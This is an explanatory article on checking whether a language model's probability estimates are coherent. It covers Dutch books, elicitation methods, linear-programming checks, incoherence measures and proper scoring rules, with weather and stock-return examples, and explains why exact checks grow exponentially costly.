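# Checking whether a language model's probabilities are coherent: exact and sampling-based methods

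## What does it mean for a model's probabilities to be coherent?

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution could produce all of them together. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 proposed this as a standard for a person's degrees of belief. Researchers now apply it to large language models because people ask these models how likely a recession or a flood is and may act on the answer. Incoherence usually shows up only when a model gives probabilities for related questions, such as the chance of rain, the chance of no rain, and the chance of rain if the wind turns.

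### Events, atoms and distributions

An event is something that either happens or doesn't, and whose probability we ask the model for. Let A be rain in Boston tomorrow and B be rain in New York tomorrow. There are four possibilities: rain in both cities, only in Boston, only in New York, or in neither. Each is called an atom, which is a logically possible combination of outcomes for all the events. If B were instead "rain somewhere in the United States tomorrow", A could not happen without B, so there would be only three atoms.

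A probability distribution gives every atom a number, none of them negative, and the numbers add up to 1. For example:

| | Rain in New York (B) | No rain in New York | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in Boston (A) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| No rain in Boston | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The probability of A is the sum of the probabilities of the atoms in which A happens, which is 0.50. The probability of B, calculated the same way, is 0.40. The joint probability of A and B, the chance that both happen, is 0.30. The conditional probability of B given A is the share of A's probability that comes from atoms in which B also happens, which is 0.30 divided by 0.50, or 0.60. A model's joint estimate and conditional estimate are the values it gives for these last two probabilities.

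A tester has only a language model's answers, say 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.45 for both, and must work out whether any such table fits them. No table fits these answers, because rain in New York alone would need a probability of 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05. With a joint estimate of 0.30, the table above fits. A joint estimate of 0.20 would also pass, but with a different table, since coherence does not determine which distribution the model should have. A panel is a set of related events that a tester checks together in this way.

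### The simplest Dutch book

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that it will rain in Boston tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. If each probability is the price at which the model would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, a bettor can sell it both tickets for 1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the model loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. If both probabilities were 0.4, the bettor could buy both tickets for 0.80 and collect 1.

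A Dutch book is a set of bets like this one, made at the forecaster's own prices, on which the forecaster loses whatever happens. The arbitrage profit is the largest guaranteed gain per unit staked. In the example, the bettor gains 0.20 on two bets of one unit each, so the arbitrage profit is 0.10. De Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent, so a computer can test for incoherence by searching for one. The bets are hypothetical. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, computed arbitrage profits for fifteen models' forecasts of stock returns only to measure how incoherent the forecasts were.

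### Coherent, accurate, calibrated

Coherent forecasts can still be useless. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150 percent. This forecaster assigns probability 1 to a single atom and 0 to the rest, which is a valid probability distribution, so no bettor can make a Dutch book against the forecaster.

Calibration is different from coherence. A forecaster is calibrated if 70 percent of the events to which it gives a probability of 70 percent happen, and likewise for every other probability it uses. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) shows that calibrated confidences can be uninformative. Suppose a model gets 70 percent of its answers right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish answers it reliably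 gets right from lucky guesses. Its confidences can also be incoherent. If it answers the same question "Lyon" on one run and "Marseille" on another, both answers get 0.7, for a total of 1.4, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers cannot sum to more than 1.

Calibration also depends on the choice of questions. The same constant 0.7 is badly miscalibrated if we keep only the questions that this model got wrong. Coherence depends on which events are in the panel, because adding an event can expose a contradiction, though it can never remove one.

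The properties are distinct, but they are not unrelated in practice. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven current models problems with a computable true probability. He asked for the target probability directly and also for the pieces from which the law of total probability rebuilds it. For the two cities that law reads

$$P(B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) + P(\text{not-}A)\,P(B \mid \text{not-}A).$$

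Within every model, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when it was further from the rebuilt one, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash points out that some of this is arithmetic, because if two routes to the same number disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't show that the answer is right, though, since both routes can give the same wrong number.

### Getting a probability out of a model

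The procedure that produces the number is called elicitation. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) sorts the usual techniques into three types and illustrates them with the film *Fight Club*.

The most obvious way to get a probability from a model is to ask it to state one, for example by asking how confident it is that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. This works with any chatbot and any event that words can describe, including conditional ones, and both Potash and Andrews and Sarkar use it. But the numbers tend to be coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that stated confidences are mostly between 80 and 100 percent and mostly multiples of 5.

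A tester can derive a model's probability for a statement from its token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The tester presents the statement, asks for "True" or "False", and divides the probability of "True" by the sum of the probabilities of both answers. This takes one call and gives a fine-grained figure, provided the tester has access to the probabilities. The figure also depends on the temperature, a user setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. If "True" and "False" have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 1, halving the temperature squares the odds from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, which raises "True" to 0.90 without any change to the model itself. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary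 choice.

One can also ask the model a hundred times who directed the film and count the answers. If "David Fincher" comes back 95 times, the frequency is 0.95. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that sampling takes thousands of calls per distribution when unlikely outcomes matter. The method also assumes that the spread of answers reflects the model's uncertainty, which Matta and colleagues call sampling faithfulness. This might not hold, because a forecaster who is 70 percent sure of rain, for example, could reasonably answer "rain" every time.

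The techniques can give very different results. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the token probabilities of an answer explained only 4.9 percent of the variation in the model's stated confidence in that answer in the same run. These were the probabilities of the answer's own words, which is not quite the true-or-false method. There is also no consensus on which signal is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies with opposite findings, while *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) reports an advantage for token probabilities in preliminary tests on multiple-choice questions.

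So a finding that a model is coherent or incoherent applies to the model together with the method used to elicit its probabilities. Matta and colleagues give an example from a Qwen reasoning model. Its stated confidences clustered near 1, so it did well on a test of the product rule simply because 1 × 1 = 1. Repeated sampling from the same model gave confidences across the whole range. On 31 percent of the questions, the model was then more confident of a two-step answer than of the second step alone with the first step supplied, which violates a basic rule of probability.

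Whichever technique they use, testers usually ask each question in a separate session, so that the model cannot see its other answers. A model that has already written 0.6 for rain can get 0.4 for no rain by subtraction. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, about fourteen events concerning a stock's next-day return, one per session, and found a mean arbitrage profit of about 0.002 per unit staked. When they put all fourteen in one query, the profit fell to roughly what rounding would produce. This result covers only one model and one panel of questions, but it suggests that the model can make its probabilities consistent when it gives them together. Separate sessions are closer to ordinary use, where different people ask different questions and share no context. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) adds that the tester should keep the model's assigned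 role the same throughout a panel, since it is unclear why a weather forecaster and some other persona should agree.

### Does a language model have any beliefs to be coherent?

Philosophers call degrees of belief credences, and a serious objection is that language models may not have them. Keeling and Street think it plausible that they do but find the evidence inconclusive. Training teaches a model to imitate human language, so it could report confidence whether or not anything inside it corresponded to the report. Token probabilities are also hard to read as credences, because they attach to strings of text rather than propositions. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same proposition, so a tester can add their probabilities together, but Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70 percent probability of "Yes" with a 12 percent probability of "probably" into one credence.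 Rewording the question can also change the probabilities. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) goes further and argues that in language models credences attach to phrasings rather than propositions. It acknowledges that a pure language model would refute this claim by staying coherent under paraphrase and translation.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, are more willing to speak of credences. They define a model's credence in a proposition as its probability of assenting divided by its probability of either assenting or dissenting, which excludes hedged replies. They worry more about why a model should be coherent at all. In its initial training, a model learns to reproduce text from the internet and elsewhere. That text contradicts itself, so a model that reproduced it faithfully would be incoherent too.

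They answer that further training for truthfulness changes what the model is supposed to do, and that anything that aims at truth has reason to be coherent. They rely on a result that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. Joyce showed that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth however the world turns out. Closeness can be measured by adding up the squared distance of each credence from 1 if the statement is true and from 0 if it is false, so a lower score is better. Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not A is true, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50 in both cases.

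The Dutch book argument is a weaker reason to require coherence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, an incoherent agent can decline to bet, and reversing the bets turns the sure loss into a sure gain. A language model also has no money to lose.

Most of this doesn't need to be settled before testing a model. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match any "true" beliefs. If a model gives 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, someone who plans a week around those numbers has a problem whatever is going on inside the model. The arithmetic of 0.52 against 0.50 also holds whether or not the model believes the numbers. However, a failed test doesn't show whether the beliefs or the elicitation are at fault, because, as Matta and colleagues point out, it refutes the combined claim that the model's beliefs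 are coherent and that the elicitation reports them faithfully. Either failure is bad enough for a user who needs probabilities. Stated probabilities are still informative, at least in strong models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' underlying beliefs from many responses and found that, for the best models, one stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of the full inference. It was a much poorer summary for weak models.

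### Testing before the outcome is known

Unlike accuracy and calibration, coherence can be checked without knowing what happened. The check requires only the model's answers and the logical relations among the events, which the tester knows from having written the questions. Andrews presents this as the main advantage, because a tester can generate panels in large numbers and score them without outcome data or human judges. He also makes clear that a model with a terrible distribution could pass, so these tests supplement tests of accuracy and calibration.

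The advantage is greatest for distant events. Andrews and Sarkar asked for probabilities of one-day stock returns two, five and ten years after dates in late 2025, and obtained mean arbitrage profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 per unit staked. Nobody can score the accuracy of the ten-year forecasts before 2035.

There are three kinds of coherence check. An exact check decides whether a whole panel of questions is coherent, using every implication of the probability axioms for that panel. A bounded check tests one rule on a tuple, a small group of usually two to four questions. Passing such a check on every pair of questions does not establish that one distribution fits them all, as *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges of its own pairwise tests. A sampled check applies a test to randomly chosen tuples or sub-panels (parts of a panel)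 instead of to all of them.

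## How does an exact check work?

An exact check rests on de Finetti's theorem that stated probabilities, treated as ticket prices, allow a Dutch book exactly when they are incoherent.

If a distribution reproduces the prices, nobody can make a Dutch book. Under that distribution, every ticket pays on average exactly what it costs, so any combination of bets has an average profit of zero, whereas a combination that won in every atom would have a positive average. The converse is harder to show, but it makes the check exact. If nobody can make a Dutch book, then some distribution reproduces the prices. As Andrews points out, a model that passes has therefore passed every possible coherence test of those same answers. Asking new questions could still reveal that the model is incoherent.

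### Looking for a distribution

Take the earlier answers of 0.5 for rain in Boston (A), 0.4 for rain in New York (B) and 0.45 for rain in both. The tester starts by listing the four atoms. Next comes a matrix M, with a row for each event and a column for each atom. An entry is 1 if the event happens in that atom and 0 if it doesn't. The stated probabilities go into a column p, shown here on the right:

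| | Both cities | Only Boston | Only New York | Neither | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in Boston | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Rain in New York | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Rain in both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

A distribution π is a column of four numbers, one for each atom. Multiplying M by π adds up, for each event, the probabilities of the atoms in which it happens. The answers are coherent exactly when some π satisfies

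$$M\pi=p,\qquad \pi_j\ge 0\ \text{for every atom } j,\qquad \sum_j \pi_j=1.$$

The rain answers have no solution since, as before, rain in New York alone would need a probability of −0.05.

This is a linear program, a problem of finding values that satisfy linear equations and inequalities, usually while maximizing or minimizing a linear quantity. Standard software can solve it. Andrews notes that the solving time grows only polynomially with the number of atoms and events, although the number of atoms can increase very rapidly as the panel grows.

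*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) develops a geometric picture of the check in detail. Each column of M lists which events happen in one atom, and Mπ is a weighted average of the columns, so the coherent answers fill a solid whose corners are the columns. For A, B and their conjunction, the solid is a tetrahedron, and its four faces correspond to four inequalities: the joint probability is at least 0, at most P(A), at most P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. The answers P(A) = 0.5, P(B) = 0.4 and P(A and B) = 0.45 lie outside the solid because the joint probability exceeds P(B). For any panel, the faces give every inequality a tester would need, with none redundant, but a linear program can check coherence without working them out.

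### Looking for a Dutch book

The same question has a betting form, which also measures how incoherent the answers are. Let the bettor put a stake $b_i$ on event i, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. If atom j comes true, the profit is the sum of $b_i(M_{ij}-p_i)$ over all the events, and the guaranteed profit is the lowest of these sums over all the atoms. A bettor who could raise the stakes without limit could make any sure profit as large as he liked, so Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake at one unit:

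$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The software computes the arbitrage profit with another linear program, which maximizes a number s subject to the condition that the profit is at least s in every atom.

For the rain answers, the bettor buys half a ticket on rain in New York for 0.20 and sells half a ticket on rain in both cities for 0.225. Whenever the ticket he sold pays out, the one he bought does too, so he gains at least 0.025. If it rains only in New York, he gains 0.525.

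To see whether he could guarantee more, look for the coherent probabilities that come closest to the stated ones, where closeness means that the largest single error is as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_i\ |(M\pi)_i-p_i|.$$

Raising 0.40 to 0.425 and lowering 0.45 to 0.425 makes the rain answers coherent, with a largest error of 0.025. Suppose this coherent distribution were the true one. The bettor's average profit on each event would be his stake times the error in its price, which is at most 0.025 times the size of the stake. Since the sizes of his stakes add up to at most 1, his average total profit would be at most 0.025. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit, so no Dutch book can guarantee more than 0.025.

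The same argument works for any panel. A bettor's guaranteed profit per unit staked cannot exceed the largest error of any coherent set of probabilities. The best bet always reaches the lowest of these limits, which is the smallest achievable largest error. This result is known as duality. Andrews and Sarkar derive it from the minimax theorem by treating the problem as a game in which the bettor chooses the bets and an opponent chooses the distribution. Because the average profit is linear in each player's choice, it makes no difference who moves first.

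Because of this equality, anyone can confirm a solver's result by hand if it returns both the bets and the nearest coherent probabilities. The equality also limits the effect of rounding. Reporting probabilities to four decimal places moves each of them by at most 0.00005, so rounding alone can't produce an arbitrage profit larger than that. With two decimal places, the limit is 0.005.

However, the measure reflects only the worst problem, so a model with ten separate contradictions of the same size scores no worse than a model with one. If a panel consists of two logically unconnected groups of events, its arbitrage profit is the larger of the two groups' profits, because the bettor earns the most by putting his entire stake on the more profitable group.

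### An example from stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar divided a stock's next-day return by the standard deviation of its returns over the previous 60 days and sorted the result into four ranges with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These four ranges are the atoms, and they can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events.

In one particularly incoherent case, the stated probability was 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the stated probability of a return between −1 and 1 was 0.8167. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. He keeps the difference of 0.0111 whatever the return is, because he collects a third and pays out a third if it lands between −1 and 1, and no ticket pays otherwise.

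The nearest coherent answers give the same figure. The gap between 0.8167 and 0.7833 is 0.0334. Raising each narrow probability by a third of the gap and lowering the wide one by the same amount closes it, so no probability has to move by more than 0.0111.

The solver put the whole stake on these three of the 14 events. It needed no separate rule to check whether the probabilities of the two narrow ranges added up to that of the wide one, because M already contains every consequence of the probability axioms for the 14 events.

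### Adding conditional estimates

A conditional estimate isn't the probability of a single event, so it has no row of zeros and ones in M. De Finetti's solution was a bet that lapses if the supposition turns out false. A ticket on A given B, bought at price q, pays 1 if both happen and nothing if B happens without A. If B doesn't happen, the bettor gets his money back. His profit is therefore 1 − q, −q or 0. A distribution agrees with the estimate if the average profit is zero, which means

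$$\pi(A\text{ and }B)=q\,\pi(B).$$

Because the model has already stated q, this equation is linear in π, and the tester can add it to the program. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane prove that a list of conditional and unconditional estimates is safe from Dutch books exactly when a single distribution satisfies all such equations.

Suppose a model gives 0.5 for B, 0.6 for A given B, and 0.2 for both. The equation requires a joint probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A bettor can buy the joint ticket for 0.20, sell the conditional ticket for 0.60, and sell six tenths of a ticket on B for 0.30. If B doesn't happen, he refunds the 0.60 and keeps 0.10. If B happens, he pays 0.60 on the B ticket and again keeps 0.10, because if A happens too, the joint ticket's payout covers what he owes on the conditional ticket. His stakes total 2.6 units,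 so the arbitrage profit is about 0.038 per unit staked.

An exact check can miss a contradiction when B can have probability zero. Schervish and colleagues consider a forecaster who gives 0.9 to one event and 0.7 to another, both conditional on B, although the two events can't happen together. The probabilities add up to 1.6, but no Dutch book exists. A distribution with π(B) = 0 satisfies both equations, since each becomes 0 = 0, and a bettor can't guarantee a profit from bets that are all called off if B is false. Some stricter definitions of coherence require the probabilities conditional on B to form a proper distribution even when B has probability zero. A tester could adopt one of these, or could also ask the model for the probability of B, since any positive answer would expose the contradiction.

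How much of the incoherence the check reveals depends on the probability the model gives B. If that probability is 0.5, the arbitrage profit is about 0.115. If it is 0.01, the profit is only about 0.0023, because the bets on the two conditional estimates would almost always be called off, even though the estimates are just as absurd. A small arbitrage profit is therefore weak evidence that a model's estimates conditional on unlikely events are sound.

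Another difficulty arises if the tester wants the nearest coherent set of estimates as well as a verdict. The conditional estimate q must then be free to change along with the others, so the equation contains a product of two unknowns. The coherent sets no longer form a convex solid, which is one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. For example, with the estimates in the order P(B), P(A given B), P(A and B), the sets (0.2, 0.2, 0.04) and (0.8, 0.8, 0.64) are both coherent. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0.34), is incoherent because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

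In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, so a solver can stop there. In a non-convex problem, the solver may stop at a set of estimates that is the best only among nearby ones. Weighting the squared error of each conditional estimate by the probability of its supposition makes the problem convex again, but errors about unlikely suppositions then again count for very little.

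### How incoherent is 0.5 and 0.6?

Arbitrage profit is one way to measure the degree of incoherence. Hess and Levine's general method is to choose a measure of distance between two sets of probabilities, then find the smallest distance from the stated set to a coherent one. With any sensible measure, this distance is zero exactly when the answers are coherent, so the choice of measure doesn't change which models pass, but it does change how incoherent a failing model is rated.

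Suppose a model gives 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation. The coherent pair that minimizes the largest error is 0.45 and 0.55, so the arbitrage profit is 0.05. The same pair minimizes the sum of squared errors, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. Hess and Levine also use a version with twice this value, 0.01, which is the square of the amount by which the model's two probabilities add up to more than 1. Scores from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking how each is scaled.

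The Kullback-Leibler divergence comes from information theory. If an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it q, the divergence is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This divergence is the extra surprise that the forecaster should expect from using q instead of p, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The smallest divergence between a coherent pair and the answers 0.5 and 0.6, summed over the two questions, is 0.0102. Hess and Levine also consider the divergence with p and q swapped, which gives 0.0101 here. They show that minimizing the swapped version, weighted by the number of trials, gives the maximum-likelihood estimate when each stated probability is a frequency from independent trials. The swapped version is therefore a natural choice when a tester gets probabilities by counting a model's answers over repeated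 runs.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure incoherence with a different kind of bet. They treat the model's answers as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, a trading mechanism that changes its prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where a negative gain is a loss. Their metric is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. It needs no cap on the stakes, because the price gets worse as the trader buys more. For an event and its negation, with stated probabilities x and y, they derive

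$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{x(1-y)}+\sqrt{(1-x)y}\right).$$

For 0.5 and 0.6, this is about 0.01. The trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. He then gains more on one question than he loses on the other, and the difference is the same whether or not the event happens.

Paleka and colleagues chose this metric partly because simpler ones penalize errors near 0 and 1 too little. In their example, a model gives 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its negation. The total is off from 1 by 0.1, just as it is for 0.5 and 0.6. But giving the event 0.89 implies an 11 percent chance of its negation, and the model gave the negation only 1 percent.

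| Measure | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.89 and 0.01 | Coherent pair nearest to 0.89 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error (arbitrage profit) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.94 and 0.06 |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.94 and 0.06 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.0102 | 0.057 | 0.966 and 0.034 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence, swapped | 0.0101 | 0.051 | 0.94 and 0.06 |
| Logarithmic market | 0.0102 | 0.057 | 0.966 and 0.034 |

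The best measure depends on what the probabilities are for. Someone buying insurance against a rare disaster cares a great deal whether its probability is 1 percent or 11 percent, and the logarithmic measures reflect that. These measures can also become infinite. If a model gives probability 1 to both an event and its negation, its divergence from every coherent pair is infinite, while its arbitrage profit is 0.5.

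The market metric also shrinks faster than arbitrage profit as the discrepancy gets smaller. If the second answer is 0.51 instead of 0.6, the excess over 1 and the arbitrage profit both shrink by a factor of ten, while the market metric shrinks by a factor of about a hundred, to 0.0001. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the market metric reaches 0.01, a threshold they picked to match the pair 0.5 and 0.6. The same threshold would be much stricter for arbitrage profit, since for two answers near one half a profit of 0.01 means an excess of only 0.02.

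### Why the nearest coherent forecast scores better

Schervish and colleagues report that de Finetti worried a forecaster in the betting test might take the opponent's beliefs into account when choosing prices. So he proposed a second test that replaces betting with a penalty for inaccuracy. Stated probabilities fail this test if some other set of probabilities would have a lower penalty whatever happens. He showed that the two tests always agree when the penalty is squared error.

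Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extend this result from squared error to a class of penalties. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster always expects a lower penalty from reporting the probability he believes than from reporting any other. Squared error is proper. For example, someone who believes that an event has probability 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if he reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if he reports 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because the same exaggeration would lower his expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. Predd and colleagues prove that under any continuous proper scoring rule, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with a strictly lower total penalty in every atom. If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every atom.

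Predd and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast of 0.95 for one event and 0.55 for another that must happen whenever the first does, such as rain in Boston and rain in Massachusetts. The nearest coherent forecast by squared error is 0.75 for both. The table gives the total squared penalty for the original forecast, the nearest coherent one, and a second coherent forecast, 0.60 and 0.90, which they use for comparison.

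| What happens | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.60 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in Boston | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.170 |
| Rain in Massachusetts, but not in Boston | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.370 |
| No rain in Massachusetts | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.170 |

Both coherent forecasts beat the incoherent one in every row. The nearest one has the larger guaranteed improvement, 0.08, which equals its squared distance from the original (0.2² + 0.2²). The guarantee covers the total, not each probability separately. If it rains in Boston, the original Boston probability of 0.95 is better than 0.75, but the improvement in the Massachusetts probability outweighs that loss.

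The proof for squared error is geometric. Each atom is a corner of the convex solid of coherent forecasts, and the penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the atom that turns out to be true. Moving a forecast from outside the solid to the nearest point of the solid brings it closer to every corner, so the penalty falls whichever atom is true.

Other scoring rules need a different notion of distance. Write s(1, q) for the penalty on a forecast of q if the event happens, and s(0, q) for the penalty if it doesn't. The matching distance from p to q is the extra penalty that someone should expect for forecasting q when the probability is p:

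$$\ell(p,q)=E(p,q)-E(p,p),\quad\text{where}\quad E(p,q)=(1-p)\,s(0,q)+p\,s(1,q).$$

Here E(p, q) is the expected penalty for forecasting q. For squared error, the distance is (p − q)². For the logarithmic rule, whose penalty is the surprise, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. These distances are called Bregman divergences, and the geometric argument also holds for them. Hess and Levine restate the result to include the size of the gain. In every atom, the nearest coherent forecast has a lower penalty than the original, by at least the distance between the two forecasts.

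The distance used to find the nearest coherent probabilities has to match the scoring rule. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.89 and its negation 0.01, the nearest coherent pair by Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.966 and 0.034. When the event doesn't happen, this pair has a squared-error penalty of 1.866, which is worse than the original pair's 1.772. The nearest coherent pair by squared error, 0.94 and 0.06, has a lower squared-error penalty than the original whether or not the event happens.

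The largest error does not correspond to any proper scoring rule, so the probabilities that minimize it have no such guarantee, and they may not be unique. For the rain answers 0.5, 0.4 and 0.45, changing the last two to 0.425 gives the smallest possible largest error, and the forecast for Boston can then be anything from 0.475 to 0.525. If a solver returns 0.525 and it stays dry in both cities, the total squared penalty rises from 0.6125 to 0.6369. Arbitrage profit is a sound measure of incoherence, but someone who wants to correct a model's forecasts should use the distance that corresponds to the scoring rule they care about.

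The theorem also explains why the logarithmic market and the Kullback-Leibler divergence gave the same numbers. The market pays a trader the amount by which his prices improve on the model's logarithmic score. A trader who moves the prices to the nearest coherent ones is guaranteed a profit at least equal to the divergence. No trader can guarantee more, because if the nearest coherent distribution were true, the divergence would be the highest average profit available. The two measures therefore agree on any set of unconditional estimates.

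Continuity of the scoring rule matters. Predd and colleagues left open what happens when the rule is discontinuous, and Schervish and colleagues found a counterexample. Their rule is squared error plus an extra penalty of 0.5 for each forecast on the wrong side of one half. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to an event and 0.7 to its negation, one of the two forecasts is on the wrong side whatever happens. The total penalty is 1.15 if the event happens and 0.95 if it doesn't. For the coherent forecast of 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 1.0 in both cases, and for every other coherent forecast it exceeds 1.5 in one of them. So no coherent forecast beats the original in both cases, though some incoherent ones do, such as 0.55 and 0.65.

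A similar result holds for conditional estimates, despite the loss of convexity. Schervish and colleagues score such an estimate only if its supposition comes true, and they prove that under continuous proper rules, for any incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. Their proof uses a version of the minimax theorem instead of the geometric argument. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, extends the result of Predd and colleagues to scores that are not simply the sum of a separate penalty for each event.

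## Why does exact checking become infeasible as the questions multiply?

For an exact check, the tester has to ask the model every question, work out how the events are logically related, and compute whether some distribution fits the answers. All three steps took little work in the examples so far. The fourteen stock-return events took fourteen queries, their relations followed from the way Andrews and Sarkar built them, and the computation involved only four atoms.

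### How the atoms multiply

The number of atoms depends on how the events are related as well as how many there are. For example, a hundred events of the form "the temperature in Boston will exceed x degrees at noon tomorrow", each with a different x, have only 101 atoms, because a temperature above one threshold is also above all the lower ones.

For rain in different cities, by contrast, every combination of outcomes is possible, even when the weather is correlated, as it is in Boston and New York. Each new city therefore splits every existing atom in two, so n such events give 2ⁿ atoms. The last column of the table gives the time a computer would need just to go through them at a billion per second.

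| Logically unrelated events | Atoms | Time at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a microsecond |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about a millisecond |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 138 | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ years |

### Asking the questions

A full joint distribution over n unrelated events takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one for each atom except the last, whose probability is fixed because the probabilities sum to 1. That means 1,023 questions for ten events and over a million for twenty.

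Even those answers wouldn't cover every event a tester could ask about. Any set of atoms is an event, so m atoms give 2ᵐ − 2 events, not counting the impossible and the certain one. The four ranges of stock returns gave only 14 events, but five unrelated events produce 32 atoms, which give about 4.3 billion.

In practice a tester asks far fewer questions. Asking only for the individual probabilities of unrelated events can't reveal incoherence, because a distribution that treats the events as independent can match any numbers between 0 and 1. The smallest informative set of questions adds the joint probability of every pair. For 100 events that makes 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 questions, which is manageable, though asking each one twenty times to average out noise would take 101,000 calls. Adding every group of three would require another 161,700 questions, but without them the tester can't check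 whether the model's three-way estimates are consistent with the rest.

### Working out how the events are related

An exact check starts from a list of the atoms, so someone has to know which combinations of outcomes are possible. Andrews avoids this problem by building the events out of atoms, which fixes every relation between events in advance. The questions people actually ask a model don't come with those relations specified. For example, "the central bank cuts rates by December" follows from "the central bank cuts rates in November" if both questions concern the same bank and year. Two questions about rain in Boston may be equivalent, or one may refer to the airport's rain gauge and the other to anywhere in the city.

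A hundred questions form 4,950 pairs to judge. If a person or a model gets 1 percent of them wrong, the panel will contain about 50 errors. Overlooking a relation leaves impossible atoms in the matrix, so an incoherent model may pass the check. A coherent model may fail if someone asserts a relation that doesn't hold, because this removes atoms that are possible. A cautious tester would therefore include only relations that are beyond dispute and accept that some contradictions will go unnoticed.

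Judging every pair correctly still isn't enough. If three teams compete for two places in a final, any two can qualify together but all three can't, and the pairwise judgments don't show this.

A tester could use a language model to identify how the questions are related. *SCE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler task, deciding which of several answers to a question mean the same thing. Comparing M answers two at a time takes M(M − 1)/2 calls, so the paper instead requests all the comparisons in a single prompt. In a test on detecting false sentences, with GPT-3.5 as the judge and five sampled answers for comparison, the single prompt did as well as separate comparisons (91.4 against 91.3 on the main measure). This method reduces the number of calls but not the number of judgments. The largest sets tested had 15 answers, or 105 pairs. These results don't show that a model could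 sort out 4,950 pairs in one call, especially when the possible relations include implication and exclusion as well as sameness of meaning.

### Going through every atom

Even when the tester has all the answers and knows all the relations, the linear program's running time grows with the number of atoms, which can be exponential in the number of events.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak made a well-known argument of this kind about human beliefs in 1984, and his *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988) sets out the arithmetic. A truth table for n independent propositions has one line, or atom, for each combination of true and false. A set of beliefs built from those propositions is consistent if at least one line makes them all true. Cherniak imagines an ideal computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton and runs for 20 billion years, his figure for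 the age of the universe. It would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines, too few to finish the table for 138 propositions, which has more than 3 × 10⁴¹.

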